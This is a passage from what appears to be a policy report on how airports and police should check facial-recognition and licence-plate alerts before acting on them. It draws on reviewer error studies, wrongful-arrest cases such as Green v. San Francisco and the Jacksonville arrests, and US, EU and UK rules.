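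Rankings can mislead experts too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint database searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners still spent more time on whichever print was at the top.

### Operators on London's streets

Field evidence is scarce because police forces rarely let outsiders watch operators at work. The Metropolitan Police allowed it during its early trials of live facial recognition. Fussey and Murray observed six deployments from June 2018 for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), sitting in the control rooms and following the officers outside.

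The researchers could analyse 42 alerts. Operators rejected 16 of them and sent officers after the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people officers stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist.

The review helped somewhat, since eight of the 42 alerts (19%) proved correct, while eight of the 22 people stopped (36%) were the right person. But if all 16 rejected alerts were false, operators let through 14 of 30 known false alerts (47%), more than twice the rate for untrained volunteers on the hardest pairs in the 2026 study. Worse images probably explain part of the difference. Fussey and Murray also criticise inconsistent decisions and a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone unless they saw a reason not to.

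The force's software has improved greatly since these trials, but it is less clear whether its operators have improved. In the year to September 2025, officers avoided stopping four of the ten people who set off false alerts. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they are no evidence that people now catch most of the errors.

Neither set of figures shows how many wanted people the operators let go, because nobody stopped the people whose alerts were rejected. An airport could estimate this by having a facial examiner recheck a sample of the rejected alerts.

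### Rare errors, constant alarms and little time

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool, a laboratory version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. In 2014, Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found a similar effect for mismatched faces, but an earlier face matching experiment had not, so the size of the effect in face matching is uncertain.

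Staff tend to miss what is rare in their work. Nearly everyone at a passport desk is genuine, so officers are likely to overlook impostors. An operator whose watchlist alerts are 99% false will get used to dismissing them and may dismiss a real one. With a very precise system, operators may instead accept a false alert. The Met's cameras produced about one false alert every five weeks across the whole force, and an operator who has seen hundreds of correct alerts in a row has little reason to doubt the next. Improving the software can therefore make staff less likely to catch the errors that remain.

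Frequent false alarms also make people respond more slowly or not at all, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. In a 1995 laboratory study, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants answered alarms about as often as they expected them to be true. If operators at the example airport did the same, they would answer only about one watchlist alert in 110, because 0.9% of the alerts are correct. Nobody has shown that airport operators behave this way, but the officers at Cannes, who received an alert every 30 seconds, can't have given each one much thought.

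Time pressure adds to these problems. According to the research that Hua and colleagues review, people without a time limit usually take five or six seconds to decide whether two faces match, and they make more errors when they have only two seconds. Hua and colleagues' own participants also followed the machine more often when time was short. It's uncertain whether time pressure made them accept more of its mistakes, because the machine gave only two wrong answers under each time limit.

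Suppose one operator is on duty at the example airport and a tenth of the day's alerts arrive in the busiest hour. The second row of the table adds plate alerts at Oakland's rate and video alerts at the Paris metro's rate for 1,000 cameras.

| Alerts the operator handles | Per day | In the busiest hour | Seconds for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist, 1 per 1,000 travellers | about 100 | 10 | 360 |
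| The same, plus plates and video | about 520 | 52 | 69 |
| Watchlist, 1 per 100 travellers | about 1,000 | 100 | 36 |

The six minutes in the first row are misleading because the traveller keeps walking. If the camera is 100 metres before the exit, a person moving at 1.4 metres a second reaches the exit in 71 seconds. The alert takes five seconds to appear and an officer needs 30 to reach the traveller, which leaves the operator about 36 seconds. That is long enough to compare two faces but not to telephone the police force that made the watchlist entry.

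Alerts don't arrive evenly, so some have to wait while the operator handles another. If each takes 36 seconds and ten arrive an hour, the operator is busy 10% of the time, and about one new alert in ten has to wait. At 52 an hour, about half do. An airport can give operators more time to respond by moving the camera farther from the exit, or by assigning watchlist alerts to an operator who handles nothing else.

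### Remedies for reviewer error

Choosing reviewers by ability has the best support. People differ widely in ability, and White and colleagues report that these differences persist when people retake the same test. But the test should resemble the job. In Sydney, officers' scores on the standard test correlated with how well they spotted fraudulent photographs but not with how well they recognised valid ones.

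A popular proposal is to have staff judge the faces before they see the machine's result. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 people in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one condition the machine's result appeared beside the faces, and in another it appeared only after participants had answered and only if it differed from their answer. Overall accuracy was 93% with the delayed result, not significantly better than with the immediate one.

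The delay helped people keep their own correct judgements, but they also agreed with more of the machine's errors, about 38% compared with 28% when they saw its answer at once. When a participant made the same mistake as the machine, there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. An airport that uses this method should therefore also recheck a sample of the cases in which the person and the machine agree.

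Watchlist operators can't easily judge a match before learning the machine's verdict, because the alert itself reveals it. Mixing in face pairs that the machine had rejected would make the verdict less obvious but add work. The extra pairs could also serve as test cases. Baggage screening already tests staff this way, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures and tells the screener afterwards. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced later misses. They studied visual search, so a similar benefit for face matching is plausible but unproven.

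Test cases also measure each reviewer's error rate, which alone justifies using them. Measuring a rate of about 21% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 test pairs, or 50 shifts at five pairs a shift. The software must reveal that a case was a test as soon as the reviewer decides, before anyone sends an officer.

Adding a second reviewer sounds safer than it is. The table uses the 2026 study's results for the highest interval.

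| Rule for confirming a match | False matches accepted | Genuine matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 67% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 4% | 45% |
| Both must agree, identical errors | 21% | 67% |
| Either is enough, independent errors | 38% | 89% |

If two reviewers' errors are independent, requiring them to agree cuts false matches to a fifth but also discards more than half the genuine matches. If the false matches come from faces so alike that they fool everyone, a second reviewer adds nothing. The actual benefit lies between these two cases. According to *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, research on pairs of people found that working together helped, but the pairs either did no better than the more able partner or fell short of what independent errors would predict.

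Two reviewers are even less independent when the second can see the first one's answer, when both have seen the machine's result, or when a supervisor checks a subordinate's work at the same screen. An airport that uses two reviewers should have each reviewer answer separately.

There is less evidence for shorter shifts than one might expect. People get worse at spotting mismatched faces during a long session, as Fysh and Bindemann note in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (2017). But in a 2015 experiment by Hamood Alenezi and colleagues, neither enforced rests nor a change of desk stopped the decline. Moving staff to different work may help more than a brief pause, although this needs testing.

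The newest proposal is to buy algorithms whose errors people can spot. In the highest interval, the published results imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the four algorithms and 29% of those from the worst, although all four were similarly accurate on their own. Edakoth and colleagues argue that buyers should consider this difference. The idea is sound, but each algorithm's figure in that interval rests on only three pairs of faces, no matter how many people reviewed them, so one unusually convincing pair of lookalikes could account for much of the gap. Before paying more for a product for this reason, an airport should have its own reviewers judge several dozen false matches from each candidate, using photographs from its own cameras.

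## Checks required before anyone acts on an alert

Reviewers have missed from a tenth to nearly half of the false face matches they were shown, so an airport needs more than a second look at a screen before it detains someone. Comparing two photographs again takes an operator a few seconds, while an armed stop can end in a death, so the evidence required for an action should rise with the harm it would do to an innocent person.

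### What each action requires

The scale below is a proposal based on American court rulings, police policies and the measured error rates of reviewers. It covers only actions that single someone out, not the screening that every passenger goes through.

| Action | Evidence required | Who decides | What staff record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look at the images | The alert | Control room operator | Images, score, verdict |
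| Short conversation that the person is free to end | A reviewer's confirmation and a current list entry | Officer on the spot | Reason, length, outcome |
| Refusal at a door, gate or flight | A failed manual check of the badge or travel document | Duty manager for staff, border or security officer for travellers | Document checked, reason given, how to appeal |
| Detention or search | Evidence independent of the alert, and a legal ground | Police or border officer, with a supervisor | The evidence and its source |
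| Armed stop | All of that, plus specific information about a weapon or violence | Police supervisor | Who verified what before the stop |

If a short conversation does a tenth of the harm of a wrongful stop, then under the invented harm values from the watchlist example, a conversation is justified when the alert has at least a 0.5% chance of being right, and a stop is justified at 4.8%. After a realistic review, a watchlist alert has about a 2.8% chance of being right, so an officer may walk over and ask to see a passport but does not yet have grounds to hold the person.

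Some refusals do much more harm than others. A staff door can stay shut while a guard checks the badge, and the worker loses only two minutes. A passenger whom an airline refuses to board misses the flight, so a gate agent who sees only "non-match" shouldn't make that decision alone.

Officers should record their reasons before they know how the encounter ends. If they write the record after finding drugs, the alert will look stronger than it did at the time.

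### Evidence independent of the alert

Evidence is independent of an alert if it could have come out differently had the alert been wrong. A piece of evidence $E$ multiplies the odds that the alert is right by

$$\frac{P(E\mid \text{alert right})}{P(E\mid \text{alert wrong})}$$

where both probabilities take account of what staff already know. The fingerprint rates in this table are invented, and the rates for the first comparison come from the 2026 study of untrained reviewers.

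| Check after a watchlist alert | Passes if the alert is right | Passes if it is wrong | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human comparison of the two images | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| The same person looks at the same images again and makes the same judgement | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 98% | 0.01% | 9,800 |

After the first comparison, the odds that the example airport has the right person are about 1 to 35. Looking again does not change those odds, but a fingerprint match would raise them to about 280 to 1.

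Even a fingerprint match confirms only that the person is the one on the list. Rereading the entry can't reveal a mistake in it, so staff have to ask the police force that made the entry whether it is still active and what it is based on.

### The Jacksonville arrests

Police in and around Jacksonville, Florida, have repeatedly treated a possible match from a facial recognition search as proof. None of the cases involved an airport, but an airport police force could make the same mistake with a still from a terminal camera.

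In April 2025, a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. Investigators ran surveillance footage through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, as a match. His wife says officers called him an "85% match", according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his*. The buyer then picked Richardson out of a photo lineup. Timecards later showed he had been at work nearly 400 miles away. He spent almost three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, and he lost his job and home.

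The 85% figure was presumably a similarity score, which isn't the probability that two photographs show the same person. Robert Dillon's score was 93%, and he was also innocent. Police in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach arrested him over an attempt to lure a child from a restaurant, although he lived about 300 miles away. Dillon is now suing, and Jacksonville Today's *Faulty facial recognition leads to lawsuit after Jacksonville Beach arrest* (2026) reports his claim that police concealed evidence that would have cleared him.

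The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. But Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) could identify only one other investigative step, the lineup shown to the buyer and his brother. In Dillon's lawsuit, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explains that a lineup is weak support for a face match because the software picks someone who resembles the culprit, and a witness who remembers the culprit will tend to pick that person too.

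Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a lineup 60% of the time, and an innocent man who is there by chance 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent man is there because software searched a large database for the culprit's closest lookalike, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, and a pick would multiply the odds by only 1.2. These rates are invented, but a pick is certainly weaker evidence when software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit.

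The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs the database that produced Dillon's name. In a court response quoted in Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office said that results are never "matches" and that the arrest reflects "a people problem". The office is right that officers must establish probable cause themselves, but a database operator can make the error less likely by leaving out percentages that detectives may read as probabilities.

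A call to Richardson's employer could have cleared him. Investigators should look for evidence that could clear a suspect before they ask for a warrant. Airport police often already have such evidence, since a boarding record or passport stamp can show that the suspect was in another country on the day of the offence.

### Green v. City and County of San Francisco

The leading American ruling on plate alerts arose from a one-digit misreading. On the night of 30 March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car read Denise Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The photograph was too blurred to confirm the number. The officers in the car had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the alert to other officers. A dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted and belonged to a grey GMC truck.

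Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. Sergeant Ja Han Kim saw that the first three characters of her plate matched and followed her, at one point waiting behind her at a red light, without reading the whole plate. When backup arrived, at least four officers drew their guns. Kim handcuffed her on her knees. He ran her full plate only after officers had searched her and the car.

In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, Sessions (2014) wrote for the federal appeals court for nine western states that an unconfirmed license plate alert does not by itself create the reasonable suspicion that a stop requires. The city didn't dispute this, so the court never had to weigh arguments against it, which makes the statement a slightly weaker precedent than people sometimes suggest. The parties disputed whether Kim, the officer who made the stop, could assume that the officers in the camera car had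 checked the plate. San Francisco trained officers to confirm the plate by eye and then check that it was wanted, but it had no policy on who had to do this. The court overturned a judgment for the police and sent the case back for a jury to decide.

The police also argued that a truck's plate on a Lexus was suspicious in itself, because thieves swap plates. Such a mismatch can be suspicious, but a misread produces the same one. Reading the full plate would have shown which explanation was right, and Kim admitted that he would then have had no grounds for the stop.

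Sessions treated the use of guns and handcuffs as a separate question. Even a valid suspicion of car theft doesn't normally justify them against a cooperative driver. The court's earlier rulings allowed such tactics in special circumstances, for example when police have information that the suspect is armed or when the stop closely follows a violent crime. San Francisco later paid Green $495,000 to settle.

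In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that an officer could stop a truck because its registered owner had a revoked licence, without first checking who was driving. But the officer had the right plate, and the Court said that contrary facts, such as a driver who is obviously not the owner, could remove the suspicion. In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the appeals court that decided Green's case held that police can be liable for a high-risk stop based only on reasonable suspicion that a car is stolen.

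### Procedure for a plate alert

1. A dispatcher opens the photograph and types in every character on the plate, including small or stacked ones, before seeing the text of the alert. If the plate is illegible, the alert stays unverified and every radio message about it says so.
2. The dispatcher compares the issuing state, plate type, make and colour with the list entry.
3. The dispatcher searches the source database for the plate as typed, and reads why it is listed and since when.
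4. The dispatcher asks the force that made the entry to confirm that it is still active. FBI rules give that force ten minutes to answer an urgent request about an NCIC entry and an hour for a routine one.
5. The officer behind the car reads the full plate aloud over the radio.
6. If the characters or the state differ, the dispatcher closes the alert. If everything agrees, the officer makes an ordinary stop, without drawn guns unless there is specific information about violence.

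The first step would probably have revealed the missing digits in the Range Rover stops, and the fifth would have ended the pursuit of Green's car at the red light. Only the fourth step catches a recovered rental car that is still on the list.

If the plate matches the entry but the vehicle doesn't, the plate may be stolen or the entry may be wrong. An officer can ask the driver for the registration and check the vehicle identification number, which the plate reader doesn't record.

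The first three steps might take a minute, slightly less than the 75 seconds or so that a car on the example airport's approach road takes to reach the terminal. The fourth can take ten minutes, during which an officer can watch the car at the kerb or in the car park. If the entry turns out to be out of date, the driver need never know about the alert.

### Procedure for a watchlist face match

1. An operator compares the live image with the watchlist photograph and answers "same", "different" or "unsure". Only "same" goes further.
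2. The operator checks that the entry is current and which action it authorises. An entry for a check on court conditions doesn't authorise an arrest.
3. An officer approaches, explains that a camera has suggested a possible match, and asks for a travel document.
4. The officer reads the passport's chip and compares the name, date of birth and photograph with the entry and the booking.
5. If the question is still open, the officer takes fingerprints where the law allows it and the wanted person's prints are on file.
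6. Within ten minutes of the approach, the officer releases the person or refers them to a supervisor, who may extend the time only for a named check that is under way.

A passport in another name doesn't prove that the alert is wrong, because a wanted person may travel under a false identity. It is much stronger evidence of a mistake if the passport is genuine, its chip matches the bearer, the date of birth differs from the wanted person's, and it has years of travel history. The officer should then accept it as evidence of a mistake. Shaun Thompson says London officers didn't do this when he showed them several identity documents.

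The ten-minute limit is a judgement, not a legal standard. At one false alert per 1,000 travellers, about 21 false matches a day would get past the example airport's reviewer. At ten minutes each, innocent people would lose a total of three and a half hours a day. A shorter limit would leave too little time to call another police force.

If the time limit passes without evidence that the person is the one on the list, the officer releases them. Otherwise, people would be held because a database was slow. The officer should also give the person a reference number, have the operator suppress further alerts on that face for the day, and ask the airline to hold the flight or rebook the passenger if necessary.

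### Emergencies

The strongest objection to these procedures is that an attacker may strike before the checks are finished. A reviewer who telephones another force about a man carrying a bomb is following the procedure, but the call could give the man time to detonate it.

Most precautions don't require certainty about the suspect and can begin while verification continues. Officers can move closer, a guard can hold a door shut, and staff can steer passengers to another exit. For a gun alert, an operator can switch to a live view from a second camera, which is better evidence than the frame that triggered the alert because it shows the object from another angle. An officer who then sees a gun in someone's hand has evidence independent of the software and can act at once.

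Police often have more time to check an alert than they use. Kim waited for backup before he stopped Green, and he could easily have read the seven characters on the license plate during that wait.

Closing a checkpoint for every gun alert would be intolerable if the software mistook a bag strap for a gun every day, so automatic precautions should cause little disruption and be easy to reverse. In rare cases, officers will have to act before anyone can check the alert. A procedure can allow this if the officer records why waiting was impossible and a supervisor reviews every case.

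### American federal policy

Homeland Security's Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, prohibited the Department from using a face match as the "sole basis" for law enforcement or civil enforcement action, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. It also required human examiners to review potential matches before anyone acted on them. The directive covered the TSA and CBP, but not airlines or local airport police.

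It is unclear whether the directive still applies. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project found it on the Department's website on 14 February 2025 and notes that it disappeared soon afterwards. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that the Department had rescinded it by that date. Civil liberties groups write in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) that immigration agents can apparently treat a match from a phone app as definitive even when other evidence contradicts it. The groups oppose the app, and their letter relies partly on press reports. The app searches several databases, including the Traveler Verification Service used at boarding gates.

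A broader AI directive, 139-08, now addresses some of the same issues. The version that took effect in September 2026 still prohibits the Department from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or seizures. But it lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and governmentwide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that a waiver doesn't require independent review, notice to Congress or an end date.

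Even without the waiver, "sole basis" is a weak test. A face match would pass if it were combined with a lineup built around it or a second look at the same photograph. Requiring independent evidence would exclude both.

### European, British and state rules

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has allowed police to use live face recognition in publicly accessible spaces only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In urgent cases, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. Nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

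Under the Act's preamble, an airport has both public and non-public spaces, and border control areas are not public. The limits can therefore apply to an arrivals hall but not to the passport desks next to it. The Act's definition of remote identification does not cover gates that only compare a traveller with their own passport.

A separate article of the AI Act comes closest in law to requiring a human check. Under it, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if they consider two checks disproportionate. Those are the main reasons to run a watchlist search at an airport. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed it to December 2027. It would protect people better if one of the two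 people had to use evidence other than the photographs.

Britain has no statute specifically on live face recognition. Police use it under their general powers, subject to human rights, equality and data protection law, and the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025. McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that Immigration Enforcement's rules cover watchlist safeguards, police cooperation and accuracy thresholds. These rules are departmental policy, so ministers can change them without a vote in Parliament.

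American states regulate plate readers unevenly. *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026), a Flock press release printed by Georgia CEO, counts five states that have passed legislation on the technology. That figure must cover only recent laws, because at least 16 states had statutes by 2022. Many of these laws concern how long police may keep the data. New Hampshire, for example, requires police to delete most readings within three minutes.

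Under Virginia's law, in force since July 2025, an alert alone is not reasonable suspicion for a stop. Before stopping a vehicle, an officer must either develop independent suspicion or confirm that the plate or vehicle matches the information in the database. This puts the principle in Green's case into statute, but an officer can comply and still stop the wrong driver if the database entry is wrong.

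### What Flock's new requirements control

On 13 August 2026, Flock's chief executive announced new safeguards, several of which become mandatory for police customers by the end of the year. The table is based on that announcement, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026).

| Subject | What Flock's system will do | What it leaves to police |
|---|---|---|
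| Searches of stored readings | Require a case code, with an emergency bypass that it flags for review | Whether the code is truthful |
| Unusual searches | Flag them and lock out the user | The review that restores access |
| Data retention | Default to 7 days instead of 30 | Existing customers keep their current period |
| Sharing with other forces | Offer a filter by type of offence | Whether to use it |
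| Alerts | Filter out low-confidence readings and match the issuing state | Confirming the plate before a stop |

Nearly all the compulsory measures address improper searches of the records by officers, which are a real problem. Kantra (2026) reports in *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* that a Georgia sheriff credited the audit tool with exposing three deputies that same week. She also quotes the ACLU's Chad Marlow, who objects that nobody knows whether the tool catches 95% of violators or 5%. The ACLU adds that officers got past an earlier filter by entering "hehehe" as the reason for a search. The Institute for Justice (2026) calls the changes "window dressing", partly because police departments still audit themselves.

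None of these measures would have prevented the wrongful stops of Feder or Esterdahl, which began with alerts rather than searches. Langley writes that no stop should rest on an unverified alert, but the announcement includes no mechanism to enforce this. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) told users to confirm the reading before acting, seven months before police in Minnesota boxed in Feder's car. Checking that the issuing state matches would stop a Colorado plate from triggering an alert for a Montana entry, but it would not have helped with the Range Rovers, because they and the faulty entry were all from New Jersey.

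Flock could enforce the check in software by requiring someone to type the plate from the photograph before the alert reaches a patrol car. The system could then block alerts where the typed plate differs from the entry and record who checked. An airport can require this in its contract or have its own dispatchers do the check.

Langley also repeats the figure of fewer than nine errors per million alerts, now described as "human-reported", which confirms that it leaves out errors nobody reports.

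### Oversight of the whole system

Before buying a system, an airport should run it on its own cameras in silent mode, with staff recording the alerts but nobody acting on them. If no false alert occurs among $n$ unlisted people, the true false-alert rate is probably below $3/n$, with 95% confidence. The example airport would therefore need 300,000 travellers, or three days, without a false alert to show a rate below one in 100,000. Showing the same for a group that makes up 5% of travellers would take 60 days, so a one-week trial can't establish that a system treats groups equally. If 300 volunteers on a test watchlist also walk through and the system detects 90% of them, that detection rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

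Once the system is in use, the airport should publish the number of people scanned, alerts, false alerts, stops, and stops that led to no further action at each site. It should break down the false alerts by age, sex and ethnicity, and estimate the make-up of the crowd from a sample, since the counts are hard to compare between groups without it. Small sites may need to combine several months of data.

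Staff should also log every override, whether they dismiss an alert, admit someone the gate refused, or stop someone even though a check did not confirm the alert. An operator who never dismisses an alert may not be looking at the photographs. A supervisor can find out by rechecking a sample of that operator's decisions.

After every wrongful stop, someone outside the unit involved should identify the earliest check that would have prevented it and trace every record that resulted from the mistake. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another innocent man caught up in a Jacksonville investigation. A police report on him survived even though a judge had ordered the case expunged, and an officer who later finds such a report may treat it as a new reason for suspicion.

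An airport should set the conditions for switching a system off before it starts using it, while nobody yet has to defend the system's record:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Seven or more false watchlist alerts in a week, where the trial predicted two or three | Suspend the watchlist search until staff find the cause |
| An armed stop without recorded verification | Stop sending alerts to patrol cars until the review is complete |
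| The local copy of a list is more than 24 hours old | Suspend alerts from that list |
| Reviewers accept more than a quarter of false test cases | No detention based on their confirmation |
| The supplier changes the algorithm | Return to silent mode and repeat the trial |

The limits are examples, and each airport should set its own from its trial. If a system is expected to produce 2.3 false alerts a week, chance alone will produce seven or more in a single week about once every two years, so the first condition should rarely stop a system that is working properly.

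The US government requires testing, monitoring, fail-safes and an appeals process for "high-impact" AI, and told agencies to discontinue any such use that didn't comply by 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Homeland Security published its updated list of AI uses months late. In that list, CBP reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers about risk management. An agency can therefore avoid the shut-off rule by reclassifying its own system. EPIC reports that the oversight board's staff recommended regular independent audits of the TSA's programme, with public results. An airport could also let its auditor suspend a system, and require the operator to show that it has fixed the fault before switching it back on.
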